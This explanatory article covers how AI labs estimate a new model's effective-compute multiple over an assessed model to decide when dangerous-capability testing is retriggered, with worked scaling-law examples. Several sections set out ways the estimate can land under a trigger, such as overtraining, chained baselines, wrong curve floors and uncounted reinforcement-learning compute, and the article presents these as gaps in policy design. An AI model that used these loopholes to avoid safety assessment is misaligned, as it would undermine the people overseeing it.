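# Estimating a new AI model's effective-compute multiple over a previously assessed model

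## What an effective-compute multiple is and what it is used for

The effective-compute multiple of a new AI model over an older one is the factor by which the older model's training compute would have to grow, with its training methods unchanged, for it to perform as well as the new one. A multiple of 4 means that the new model performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training compute. AI laboratories test models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. From 2023 onwards, they wrote the measure into their safety policies because they needed a rule for deciding whether a new model differs enough from one already tested to need the same tests again.

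*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary safety policy from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out a full assessment in four parts. Staff had to map the likely threats, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, try to draw out abilities from versions of the model without safety training, and forecast how the results would change before the next round. Anthropic wanted the assessment and the decision that followed done within about a month. A model with a multiple below 4 could skip the assessment unless six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated or the company's Responsible Scaling Officer ordered one anyway. An estimate that is too low can therefore let a model skip the tests.

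### Compute, loss and scaling curves

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. For a language model a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. The 6 comes from counting operations. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes 2 + 4. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens thus needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. One with 200 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens needs about 10^25. (Some designs use only part of their parameters on each token, and then only the active ones count.)

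The usual measure of this computation's effect is held-out loss, the model's average prediction error on text outside its training data. The model assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 1.9 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.9, or about 0.15, for the right token. Lower is better, but the loss has a floor above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The part of the loss above the estimated floor, which more compute can remove, is the reducible loss.

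Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and this regularity is what makes an effective-compute multiple possible at all. A laboratory can train a model ladder, a series of small models of increasing size, and fit a formula to their losses. The result is a scaling curve. An invented one, with numbers of a realistic size, is

L(C) = 1.70 + 0.20 × (C / 10^25)^−0.15,

where C is training compute and 1.70 is the floor. The small model above, at 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, has a loss of about 2.79 on this curve. At 10^25 FLOP the loss is 1.90, at twice that 1.880, and at ten times that 1.842. Each doubling removes about a tenth of the reducible loss that remains.

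Such a curve applies to one recipe, which is everything about how a developer trains a model apart from the amount of compute: the architecture, the data, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the settings. Changing the recipe moves the curve. If the old recipe needs 1.86 × 10^22 FLOP to reach a loss that the new one reaches with 10^22 FLOP, the new recipe has a recipe multiplier, m, of 1.86. Researchers also call this quantity compute-equivalent gain.

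### Why a count of FLOP is not enough

A rule that counted only FLOP would miss the gains from a better recipe, which gets more from the same compute. Raw compute is far easier to track, though, because a laboratory knows how many operations it has run without needing any curves. Suppose a laboratory trains a successor with exactly the compute of the model it last assessed, on a recipe four times as efficient. The ratio of training compute is 1, but the successor performs like the old model scaled up fourfold. Raw compute can also overstate improvement, because twice the compute on a recipe half as efficient yields a model no better than the old one.

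Recent progress at Anthropic shows the gap on a larger scale. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research there. The team looked at internal performance data, training compute and staffing figures, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and dropping to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other laboratories. The finding about compute matters for retesting because a developer tracking only its FLOP would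 have had no sign of the acceleration.

### The multiple and its simple form

A model's effective compute is the training compute that a fixed baseline recipe would need to match that model's performance. It measures both sources of improvement in one unit. The baseline model is the last one that went through the full dangerous-capability assessment, which may be several releases back. The effective-compute multiple, K, is the new model's effective compute divided by the baseline model's training compute.

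When the recipe multiplier is known at the scale of the new model, K follows at once. A new model trained with C_new FLOP performs as the old recipe would with m × C_new. Dividing by the baseline's compute gives

K = (C_new / C_baseline) × m.

In an invented example, a laboratory trained the assessed model with 10^25 FLOP and its successor with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, using a recipe with m = 1.86 for the successor. The successor's effective compute is 3.72 × 10^25 FLOP, and K is 2 × 1.86, or about 3.7. This is just below a fourfold trigger, the multiple at which a new full assessment becomes compulsory. With the same doubling of compute, an m of 2 or more would have reached the trigger.

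There is a second route to the same number, which starts from the finished model and needs no separate estimate of m. The laboratory measures the successor's held-out loss and looks up how much compute the old curve requires for it. On the invented curve above, a successor with a loss of 1.864 has a reducible loss of 0.164, against 0.200 for the baseline, and

K = (0.200 / 0.164)^(1/0.15) ≈ 3.7.

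The curve's small exponent becomes close to 7 here, so small differences in loss change K a lot. A multiple of exactly 4 would correspond to a loss of about 1.862, which is 0.002 lower.

Both routes make assumptions that a laboratory has to check. The simple product assumes m is the same at every scale, although a gain measured on small models may shrink or grow at full size. The second route extrapolates the old curve well beyond the compute of any model trained on the old recipe. Both use held-out loss as a proxy for the abilities that the safety tests measure, but a laboratory might prefer benchmark results or a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

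### How laboratories have defined the term

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) gave an early definition of effective compute as "roughly" the compute that a model would have taken to train without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows.) In practice, Anthropic planned to track it by how capabilities scaled, with loss on a test set as an example. The company committed to running its dangerous-capability evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

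Developers train models in discrete sizes, and serious tests take time, so a model can pass a dangerous level before anyone tests it. The fixed interval was meant to limit this overshoot by requiring tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic also designed its warning tests to trigger early, with an intended safety buffer of sixfold effective compute, and said that higher risk levels might call for tests at every doubling.

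By version 2.2, in force from May 2025, the definition had become a comparison between two models. An increase of K meant an improvement on relevant tasks "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". K has the same meaning above, though the definition doesn't specify whether the larger baseline would keep its old balance of parameters and data or get a new one suited to the bigger budget. Anthropic also planned to track performance on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, that were close to the dangers of concern, instead of loss on a general test set. This can change the estimate of K, because a recipe with better code in its training data may gain more on code than on ordinary prose.

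At the same time, the definition stopped counting fine-tuning. The 2023 version had covered improvements in both stages of training, but the later one measured only the pretrained model and left everything after pretraining to a six-month time limit. Anthropic explained that it did not yet have a metric for the effect of those improvements. This seriously limited what K measured under the policy, because a model that owed most of its progress to the later stages of training could have a low multiple and still be much more capable than its predecessor. Only the time limit or the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement would then trigger a new assessment.

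Anthropic nonetheless used the unit for more than the retesting rule. If an assessment found a model barely below a dangerous threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could cap further training at less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. And if a model needed security measures that the company could not yet provide, Anthropic would not train another of "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as an effective-compute multiple of 1 or more. Yet Anthropic called the method of tracking effective compute "an open research question", described the concept as fairly new, and reserved the right to replace it with another metric that served the same purpose.

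Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted the idea in 2024. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* defines effective compute as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. The laboratory aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. By the framework's rough conversion, a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger, though effective compute and model size have no direct relationship.

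Compute depends on parameters times tokens, so if a developer increases both by the same factor, each grows with the square root of compute. The square root of 6 is about 2.45, the top of Google's range. The bottom of the range fits a case where the training recipe supplies part of the gain. A model twice as large trained on twice the data takes four times the compute, and a recipe multiplier of 1.5 brings the effective-compute multiple to six. Google did not publish its derivation, so this is only one way to arrive at the figures.

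The hypothetical successor, with K of about 3.7, would be just below Anthropic's fourfold threshold and well below Google's sixfold one. With twice the baseline's compute, it would need m = 3 to reach Google's threshold. Neither company derived its interval from evidence about how quickly dangerous abilities appear. Google called its framework exploratory and expected it to evolve substantially, so the sixfold interval is best read as a plan made in 2024.

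### The unit in 2026

Anthropic no longer uses a numerical trigger of this kind. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, mentions the fourfold interval only in its changelog. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of a model's risks if it deploys the model publicly and judges it "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. A similar duty, with a 30-day limit, applies to models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or of automating AI research.

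The policy does not define "significantly" with a number. The underlying question is still whether a new model has moved far enough from the ones already examined. Anthropic could calculate K as evidence, but the policy does not require this. A positive answer now leads to a published risk analysis, whereas under version 2.2 it led to a full round of tests.

The policy's threshold for automated AI research still uses a closely related unit. One way to meet that threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automation. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a normal year that brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". A year at double pace would bring roughly 81-fold, which is 9 squared, because it contains two ordinary years of progress. The product 3 × 3 is the simple form of K,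 applied to a year of progress instead of a pair of models.

Because pace is an exponent, small disagreements about it become large disagreements about effective compute. On the illustrative ninefold baseline, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would mean anything from an 11-fold to a nearly 600-fold scale-up in a year. The dispute over whether Anthropic had reached the threshold was much narrower. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. On the same baseline, that is a 76-fold scale-up in a year, against the required 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of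 the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Outsiders mostly cannot redo such calculations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic also forbids its external reviewers to disclose proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost and size. Without the size, nobody outside the company can use the formula to work out even the ratio of training compute, let alone the effective-compute multiple.

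## Choosing the baseline and the definition

Before measuring anything, a laboratory has to define effective compute, choose an older model to compare against, and decide which operations count as training. In the running example, K is 3.7 and the trigger is 4, so any of these decisions can change whether K reaches the trigger.

### Multiplying or matching

People define "effective compute" in two ways. Some multiply a model's training compute by a factor m, measured on compute-optimal runs, which split their compute between model size and data to get the lowest loss. Others estimate how much compute the baseline recipe would have needed to reach the same performance. The two methods agree for compute-optimal models but give different results when a developer overtrains a model, making it smaller and training it on more data so that it is cheaper to run.

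The difference became a practical question in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic stated that the model had not reached the fourfold trigger, although it did far better than Claude 3 Opus on an internal coding test. Sonnet was also much cheaper, which suggests a smaller and more overtrained model. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had estimated effective compute by multiplying or by matching, and one of them used three hypothetical models to show why the choice mattered.

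| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, compute-optimal | N | 20N | 20 | 120N² |
| B, overtrained | N/3 | 180N | 540 | 360N² |
| C, compute-optimal | 3N | 60N | 20 | 1,080N² |

The last column is 6 × parameters × tokens. The models differ only in size and data, so m is 1 throughout. Suppose B performs about as well as A. Multiplying gives 3 from A to B and 3 from B to C, while matching gives 1 from A to B and 9 from B to C. A laboratory that multiplies could therefore get from A to C, a ninefold increase between two compute-optimal models, without either step reaching a fourfold trigger.

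This loophole also depends on the baseline. If A was the last model to get a full assessment and B skipped it, the laboratory has to compare C with A, and the multiple is 9 by either method. The problem arises when B is the baseline, either because the laboratory compares each model with its last release or because B got a full assessment for another reason, such as a six-month time limit.

### Does the overtrained model perform the same?

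The example rests on the assumption that A and B perform alike. One can test this with the best-known public scaling data, from the Chinchilla experiments of 2022. A DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula in which loss has a floor, a part that shrinks with model size and a part that shrinks with data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and fitted the formula again. With P for parameters and D for tokens, their result is

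L(P, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / P^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

The original fit was

L(P, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4 / P^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849.

If A is trained with 10^25 FLOP, like the baseline in the running example, it has 289 billion parameters and is trained on 5.8 trillion tokens, while B has 96 billion parameters and is trained on 52 trillion tokens. In the refitted formula, going from A to B raises the size term from 0.050 to 0.073 and lowers the data term from 0.045 to 0.020, so the two changes almost cancel.

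A third set of coefficients comes from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which used 217 of the Chinchilla runs, all below 10^21 FLOP. The table gives the predicted losses and the matched steps, with each loss converted to the compute that a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need to reach it.

| Coefficients | Loss of A, B and C | Step from A to B | Step from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
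| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.912, 1.910, 1.881 | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| Original fit of 2022 | 1.841, 1.821, 1.799 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.973, 1.984, 1.950 | 0.5 | 19 |

The refit supports the example almost exactly. With the original coefficients, though, even matching leaves both steps below 4, because those coefficients imply an optimum of around 70 tokens per parameter. A, with 20, is therefore short of data, and B's extra data partly makes up for the shortage. If the example starts from the original fit's optimum (about 76 tokens per parameter at this scale), the steps become 1.4 and 6.6.

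The refit is the better guide. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. Their optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with the ratio his team used to train Chinchilla.

By contrast, the 2026 coefficients make B equivalent to a model with half of A's compute. Much of the spread between the three sets of coefficients comes from extrapolation. If A is a model of 10^21 FLOP, close to the scale of the original experiments, the three sets put the step from A to B at 1.2, 1.8 and 0.9, and all three put the step from B to C above 4. Treating A and B as equal in performance is therefore a fair approximation at small scale but a guess at 10^25 FLOP. A laboratory that overtrains its models would do better to include some overtrained runs in its own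 model ladder than to use someone else's coefficients.

### The case for each method

Multiplying can be done early, because a laboratory knows its planned compute before the run begins and can measure m on small models. It can therefore schedule an assessment months ahead. The laboratory also can't lower the result by overtraining. Going from A to B, a multiple of 3 overstates the gain in performance and so errs towards more testing. The extra testing has some justification, since B costs about a third as much to run per token, and anyone with a fixed budget could run more copies of it or let it reason for longer. Multiplying understates the change when the baseline is overtrained and the successor isn't.

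Matching focuses on how far performance has moved, which is what matters for a retesting rule. The wording of version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy reflected a similar aim, tying the fourfold trigger to performance on automated tests in "risk-relevant domains". The drawback is that the laboratory needs at least a partly trained model and a curve that it can extrapolate.

The two methods agree if the laboratory measures m at the new model's actual balance between parameters and data. The simple product then still works, because that balance is part of the recipe. For B, this m is 1.1 / 3, or about 0.37.

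Correcting for the ratio of tokens to parameters can change K substantially. In the running example, the factor of 1.86 came from compute-optimal runs, and multiplying by it without this correction gives a K of 3.7. If the successor has 180 tokens per parameter and the baseline has 20, the refitted formula reduces the successor's effective compute by about 38%, and K falls to 2.3. If the ratios are swapped, K rises to about 6.

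Matching can also understate the multiple if the baseline's ratio of tokens to parameters is allowed to change. Suppose B is the baseline, and the laboratory asks how much compute B's recipe would need to match C. If the laboratory lets the enlarged B return to 20 tokens per parameter, the answer is 1,080N² FLOP, only 3 times B's training compute, which reopens the loophole. If the enlarged B keeps its 540 tokens per parameter, the refitted formula gives a multiple of about 8. A policy should state that the enlarged baseline keeps its original ratio, which Anthropic's policy did not do.

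### Which model to compare with

The natural baseline is the last fully assessed model, because the evidence about dangerous capabilities is about that model. Anthropic used it in version 2.2. However, the model may be a year old, and its training code and data may be hard to use again. The last released model is easier to work with, and the gap to measure is smaller, but a series of small increases can then add up to a large one without ever triggering a test.

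A laboratory can also freeze one recipe for good, keep a single well-measured ladder for it, and express every model in that recipe's compute. K is then the ratio of two effective computes. If the frozen recipe simply needs twice as much compute as the assessed model's at every scale, this does no harm, since both figures double and the ratio stays the same. A recipe that gains less from scale is another matter. The assessed model's invented curve has an exponent of −0.15. Take an older frozen recipe with a slightly flatter curve,

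L(C) = 1.70 + 0.22 × (C / 10^25)^−0.13.

On the frozen curve, the assessed model's loss of 1.900 corresponds to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the successor's loss of 1.864 to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a ratio of 4.6. The assessed model's own curve gives a ratio of about 3.7 for the same two models. Both figures are calculated correctly, but the first is above the trigger and the second is below it, so a policy that sets a numerical trigger has to specify which curve to use.

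### What an inefficient baseline does to the estimate

Public comparisons between companies show how much the choice of baseline can matter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a month of progress would imply an implausible annual rate of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. More likely, xAI had used far more compute on Grok 4 than the best recipes of the time required.

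For a retesting decision, this pair would be harmless if handled properly. The recipe multiplier is about 5 and the ratio of training compute is about 1/5, so K is near 1. (GPT-5 did score slightly higher on the authors' capability index, 2.65 against 2.51. By their central estimate of what compute buys, the gap is worth a factor of about 2.3, so "similar" leaves some room.)

A laboratory inflates K when it takes the baseline recipe from one model and the baseline compute from another. If it measures the successor's m against a reference recipe half as efficient as the assessed model's, it gets 3.72 instead of 1.86, and K comes out at 7.4 instead of 3.7. A K of 7.4 would be correct if the assessed model had used the less efficient recipe, because that model would then perform like one with half its compute and the successor would be further ahead.

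A dispute over the speed of algorithmic progress was about the same issue. One analysis of public models from 2023 to 2025 concluded that the training compute needed for a given benchmark score was falling about 60-fold a year. The analyst grouped models by score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At each score level, he fitted a line through the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The weighted average across levels was 57-fold a year and the median was 16-fold. A critic objected that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 were driving the result. Their developers had used enormous compute to make up for poor efficiency, so the models that came next looked like large efficiency gains.

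The analyst reran the numbers without either model. The average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models weren't the main driver, but pointed out that this was still a large fall from removing what was in effect one model, Grok 3.

Grok 3 badly distorted the fitted rate at its own level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less estimated compute. Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet wouldn't count as a 10^26 FLOP model, according to a note on software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025). The fitted rate at that level was about 30,000-fold a year, and still around 3,000-fold without Grok 3, which suggests that a few months of data can't support a yearly rate. An odd starting model can have little effect on a median over many levels, but it directly affects the result when a laboratory compares one successor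 with one baseline.

The choice between reasonable baselines changes the estimate. Ho and colleagues estimated that compute requirements fell about 6-fold a year among the most capable models of their time and about 9-fold among the most efficient ones, with wide ranges around both. A newer baseline is also not always more efficient. An online comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares three families of models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, DeepMind's Gopher family from 2021 matched the scores of the 2023 Pythia and Cerebras-GPT families with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter found no published technique that would explain the gap. On this one benchmark, a new model's multiple over Pythia would be about ten times its multiple over Gopher.

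### Counting training compute

The most detailed public rules for counting compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission wrote them to determine which models fall under the EU's AI Act, but most of them also apply to estimating an effective-compute multiple. Their general principle is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

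| Item | Rule in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|
| Weights taken over from an earlier model | Count the compute that trained them |
| Samples generated for private training data, then discarded | Count them |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Leave out |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Leave out |
| Reward models and other auxiliary models | Leave out |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Leave out |
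| Low-precision arithmetic | Count each operation in full |

The European Commission accepts two methods for estimating training compute. A developer can use the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, or it can multiply the number of chips by the running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. One model in the annex took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. The second method gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for this model at an assumed 50% utilisation, or 5.3 × 10^23 at 40%. Hardware logs also include recomputation and any training that the developer discarded after a crash. Under the general principle, the discarded training should not count, because nothing from it survives in the model.

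The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way. This is reasonable for a legal threshold but far too loose for K if the errors in the two models' counts are independent. If the reported ratio is 2, the true ratio could be from 1.1 to 3.7, so with m at 1.86, K could be between 2.0 and 6.9. Using one method for both models removes most of the problem, because an error that inflates both counts by the same factor cancels.

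The same cancellation protects against some outright mistakes. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters. If it has a trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them per token and trains on 16.7 trillion tokens, its training compute is about 10^25 FLOP. Using the total parameter count in the formula instead gives 10^26. But if the laboratory also makes this error throughout the new recipe's ladder, its estimate of m is ten times too low, and the product is still right. K is wrong when the ladder and the full-size run follow different conventions.

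Continued pretraining is a common case of this. Suppose the successor starts from the assessed model's weights, which took 10^25 FLOP, and trains for another 10^25 with the new recipe. Counting only the new training gives a ratio of 1 and K = 1.86. Under the EU rule, the total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the simple product is again 3.7, which is probably too high because only half of the compute used the new recipe. Matching avoids this problem because the laboratory looks up the successor's performance on the old recipe's curve and needs a compute count only for the baseline and its ladder.

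Reinforcement learning is harder to account for. In this stage a model generates many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. Suppose the successor has 200 billion active parameters, generates 10 trillion tokens and trains on a quarter of them. Generation then adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training adds 3 × 10^24. By the EU's reasoning about discarded samples, the unused attempts count too, because the model had to generate them to get the successful ones.

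Adding this 7 × 10^24 raises the successor's total to 2.7 × 10^25, and multiplying by 1.86 gives a K of 5.0, well over the trigger. This figure has little meaning, however, because the 1.86 came from pretraining runs, which do not measure how much an operation of reinforcement learning contributes. A laboratory can leave this stage out for both models and track it separately, as Anthropic did with its six-month limit. That is tolerable while the stage takes a few per cent of the compute. Once it takes a third or more, as it may in models built for long reasoning, the laboratory has to compare the finished models on tasks, since held-out loss on ordinary text captures little of what reinforcement learning adds.

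## Fitting scaling curves to the old and new recipes

To estimate the recipe multiplier m, a laboratory trains one ladder of small models with the old recipe and another with the new, fits a scaling curve to each, and measures how far apart the curves are along the compute axis. This takes far less compute than a full-size training run, but small errors in loss produce large errors in the compute estimate, so most of the effort goes into making the two ladders comparable.

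### The procedure

1. Freeze both recipes. The old one is whatever produced the baseline model, including its data mixture, its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and its rules for changing settings with model size. Nothing that the laboratory has learned since then goes into it.
2. Choose a range of compute budgets and train a model at each budget with each recipe. In the running example the budgets are 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. Each recipe keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters that its full-size model has.
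3. Tune the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text the model processes per step) equally well for both recipes. The best values change with model size, so tune at several small sizes and fit a rule for the larger ones.
4. Measure the loss of every finished model on the same held-out text. If the recipes use different tokenizers, calculate the loss per byte of text, because a loss per token depends on how long the tokens are.
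5. Fit L(C) = E + A·C^(−α) to each ladder. E is the floor, A sets the height of the curve above it, and α sets how fast the curve falls as compute C grows.
6. Pick a loss, read off the compute that each curve needs to reach it, and divide the old recipe's figure by the new one's. The result is m.

Training one model per budget with each recipe takes about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP in total, or 0.1% of the successor's training compute. The total stays small even with several model sizes per budget and a tuning sweep.

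For step 5, most researchers copy the method that Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla, which *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes. A program compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. It penalizes small errors by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size, so that one bad run can't pull the whole curve towards it. The program starts from many combinations of E, A and α, adjusts each until the fit stops improving, and keeps the best fit.

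The two fits should normally share one floor, because the unpredictability of a text doesn't depend on which model is predicting it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compares transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. They tuned the learning rate the same way for both and fixed the floor at 1.9 before fitting the curves. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach one loss level and 29 times to reach a lower one. The exponents differed, so there was no single m to report.

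### The running example

With C in units of 10^21 FLOP, suppose both fits have a floor of 1.70 and the reducible losses are

old recipe: 0.50 × C^(−0.10)

new recipe: 0.47 × C^(−0.10).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old recipe | Loss, new recipe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.492 | 2.445 | 0.048 |
| 10^20 | 2.329 | 2.292 | 0.038 |
| 10^21 | 2.200 | 2.170 | 0.030 |
| 10^22 | 2.097 | 2.073 | 0.024 |

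Setting the two reducible losses equal gives

m = C_old / C_new = (0.50 / 0.47)^(1/0.10) = 1.064^10 ≈ 1.86.

The successor has twice the baseline's training compute, so K is 2 × 1.86, or about 3.7. The loss level drops out of the calculation only because the exponents are equal.

The exponent α is 0.10 here, smaller than the 0.15 of the invented curve used earlier, so this curve is flatter. The value is realistic, since *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports about 0.1 for its best-tuned ladder. A flatter curve makes the estimate more sensitive to errors in loss, because the relative error in compute is roughly the relative error in reducible loss divided by α. With α at 0.10, a 1% error in reducible loss changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.01^10, or about 10%. At 10^22 FLOP the old recipe's reducible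 loss is 0.40, so a 1% error is 0.004, which is 0.2% of the total loss. K would rise from 3.7 to the trigger of 4 if the new recipe's losses at the top of the ladder were only 0.003 lower.

Published data show the same sensitivity. In September 2026 Magic, a startup that builds coding models, compared its ladder with other companies' open models in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*. It reports a loss of 0.202 bits per byte on private code for both Magic's run of 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing the two compute figures gives a multiple of 61, but Magic's fitted curve gives 48. A loss difference of about 0.001 bits per byte is enough to account for the gap, and the published losses are rounded to that precision.

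### The floor and the choice of points

None of the small models has a loss close to the floor, so E is itself an extrapolation. In the example, the old ladder's losses fall from 2.49 to 2.10, and the floor is 1.70. The table shows the K that the laboratory would get by both routes if it assumed a wrong floor and fitted only A and α to the same losses. The first route doubles the m read at 10^21 FLOP on the new ladder, and the second looks up the losses of the two full-size models (1.899 and 1.875) on the old curve.

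| Assumed floor | Fitted α, old recipe | Largest miss on the old ladder | K from the ladder gap | K from the full-size losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.012 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 1.60 | 0.085 | 0.003 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 1.70 (correct) | 0.100 | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 1.80 | 0.122 | 0.005 | 3.8 | 10 |

With a floor that is 0.10 too high, the curve still fits every point on the ladder to within 0.005, a miss that ordinary noise could hide. But the same floor raises the K calculated from the full-size losses to 10. The gap between the ladders hardly changes, because within their range both curves pass close to measured points and share the same error. Estimating m within that range is therefore much safer than extrapolating the old curve, although the laboratory must then assume that the gain holds at full size.

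The baseline model is a run of the old recipe at 10^25 FLOP, so a laboratory can check the old curve against it without training another model. Its measured loss is 1.899. The fit with a floor of 1.80 predicts 1.929 and the fit with a floor of 1.60 predicts 1.876, so both errors are obvious at this scale. The laboratory can leave the baseline out of the fit to test the curve, or include it to estimate the floor more precisely.

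Errors of this size occur in practice. When Besiroglu and colleagues refit the Chinchilla data, their estimate of the floor was 0.12 higher than the original, with a standard error of 0.03. The original paper also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the part of the loss due to limited data by about 13% for a typical dataset.

A better optimizer would have caught the Chinchilla error, but very different curves can still fit the same data almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei refitted four published ladders with the usual formula, which treats model size and data separately and so has five parameters. They then searched for other curves that matched each ladder at least as well as the standard method's fit. At 300 times the ladder's largest training compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves differed 14- to 146-fold, depending on the ladder, in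 the compute needed to reach the same loss. Poor optimization caused part of this spread, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in an artificial example with a simpler curve, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum still differed 74.6-fold.

One of the four ladders was Delphi, an open set of models that the Marin Community released with its training details. The model card for one of them, Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), cites a write-up whose title describes scaling laws that extrapolate 300-fold past the fit. That is about the distance from a ladder that stops at 3 × 10^22 FLOP to a baseline at 10^25. This is compatible with the four-ladder result, because a fit can extrapolate well even if the ladder alone gave no reason to prefer it to its rivals. For K, the ambiguity matters most when a laboratory reads a full-size model's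 loss off an extrapolated curve.

The choice of points also affects the fit. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and refitted three datasets under different choices. The best ratio for large budgets came out below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only models at or below that ratio, and above 22 when they kept only models with at least 22. Leaving out their largest models also changed the result considerably. Both ladders should therefore cover the same budgets, and a laboratory that drops a failed run or the smallest models from one ladder should drop the corresponding runs from the other.

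Some researchers add losses measured partway through each run to get more data points. In tests by Li and colleagues, this only sometimes made the fits more stable. The extra points also add less information than points from separate runs, because measurements from one run share the same random variation.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreement

The best-studied case of ladders giving a wrong answer concerns how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that, with ten times the compute, a developer should use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. Two years later Hoffmann's team concluded that both should grow about 3.2-fold. By then, developers had used Kaplan's rule to size several large models, including GPT-3.

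Porian and colleagues used more than 900 training runs to find why Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results differed. They first reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected one thing at a time and measured the change in the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. On one of their datasets, the exponent started at 0.84, near Kaplan's original 0.88 (0.73 after an adjustment for batch size). Hoffmann's value was 0.50.

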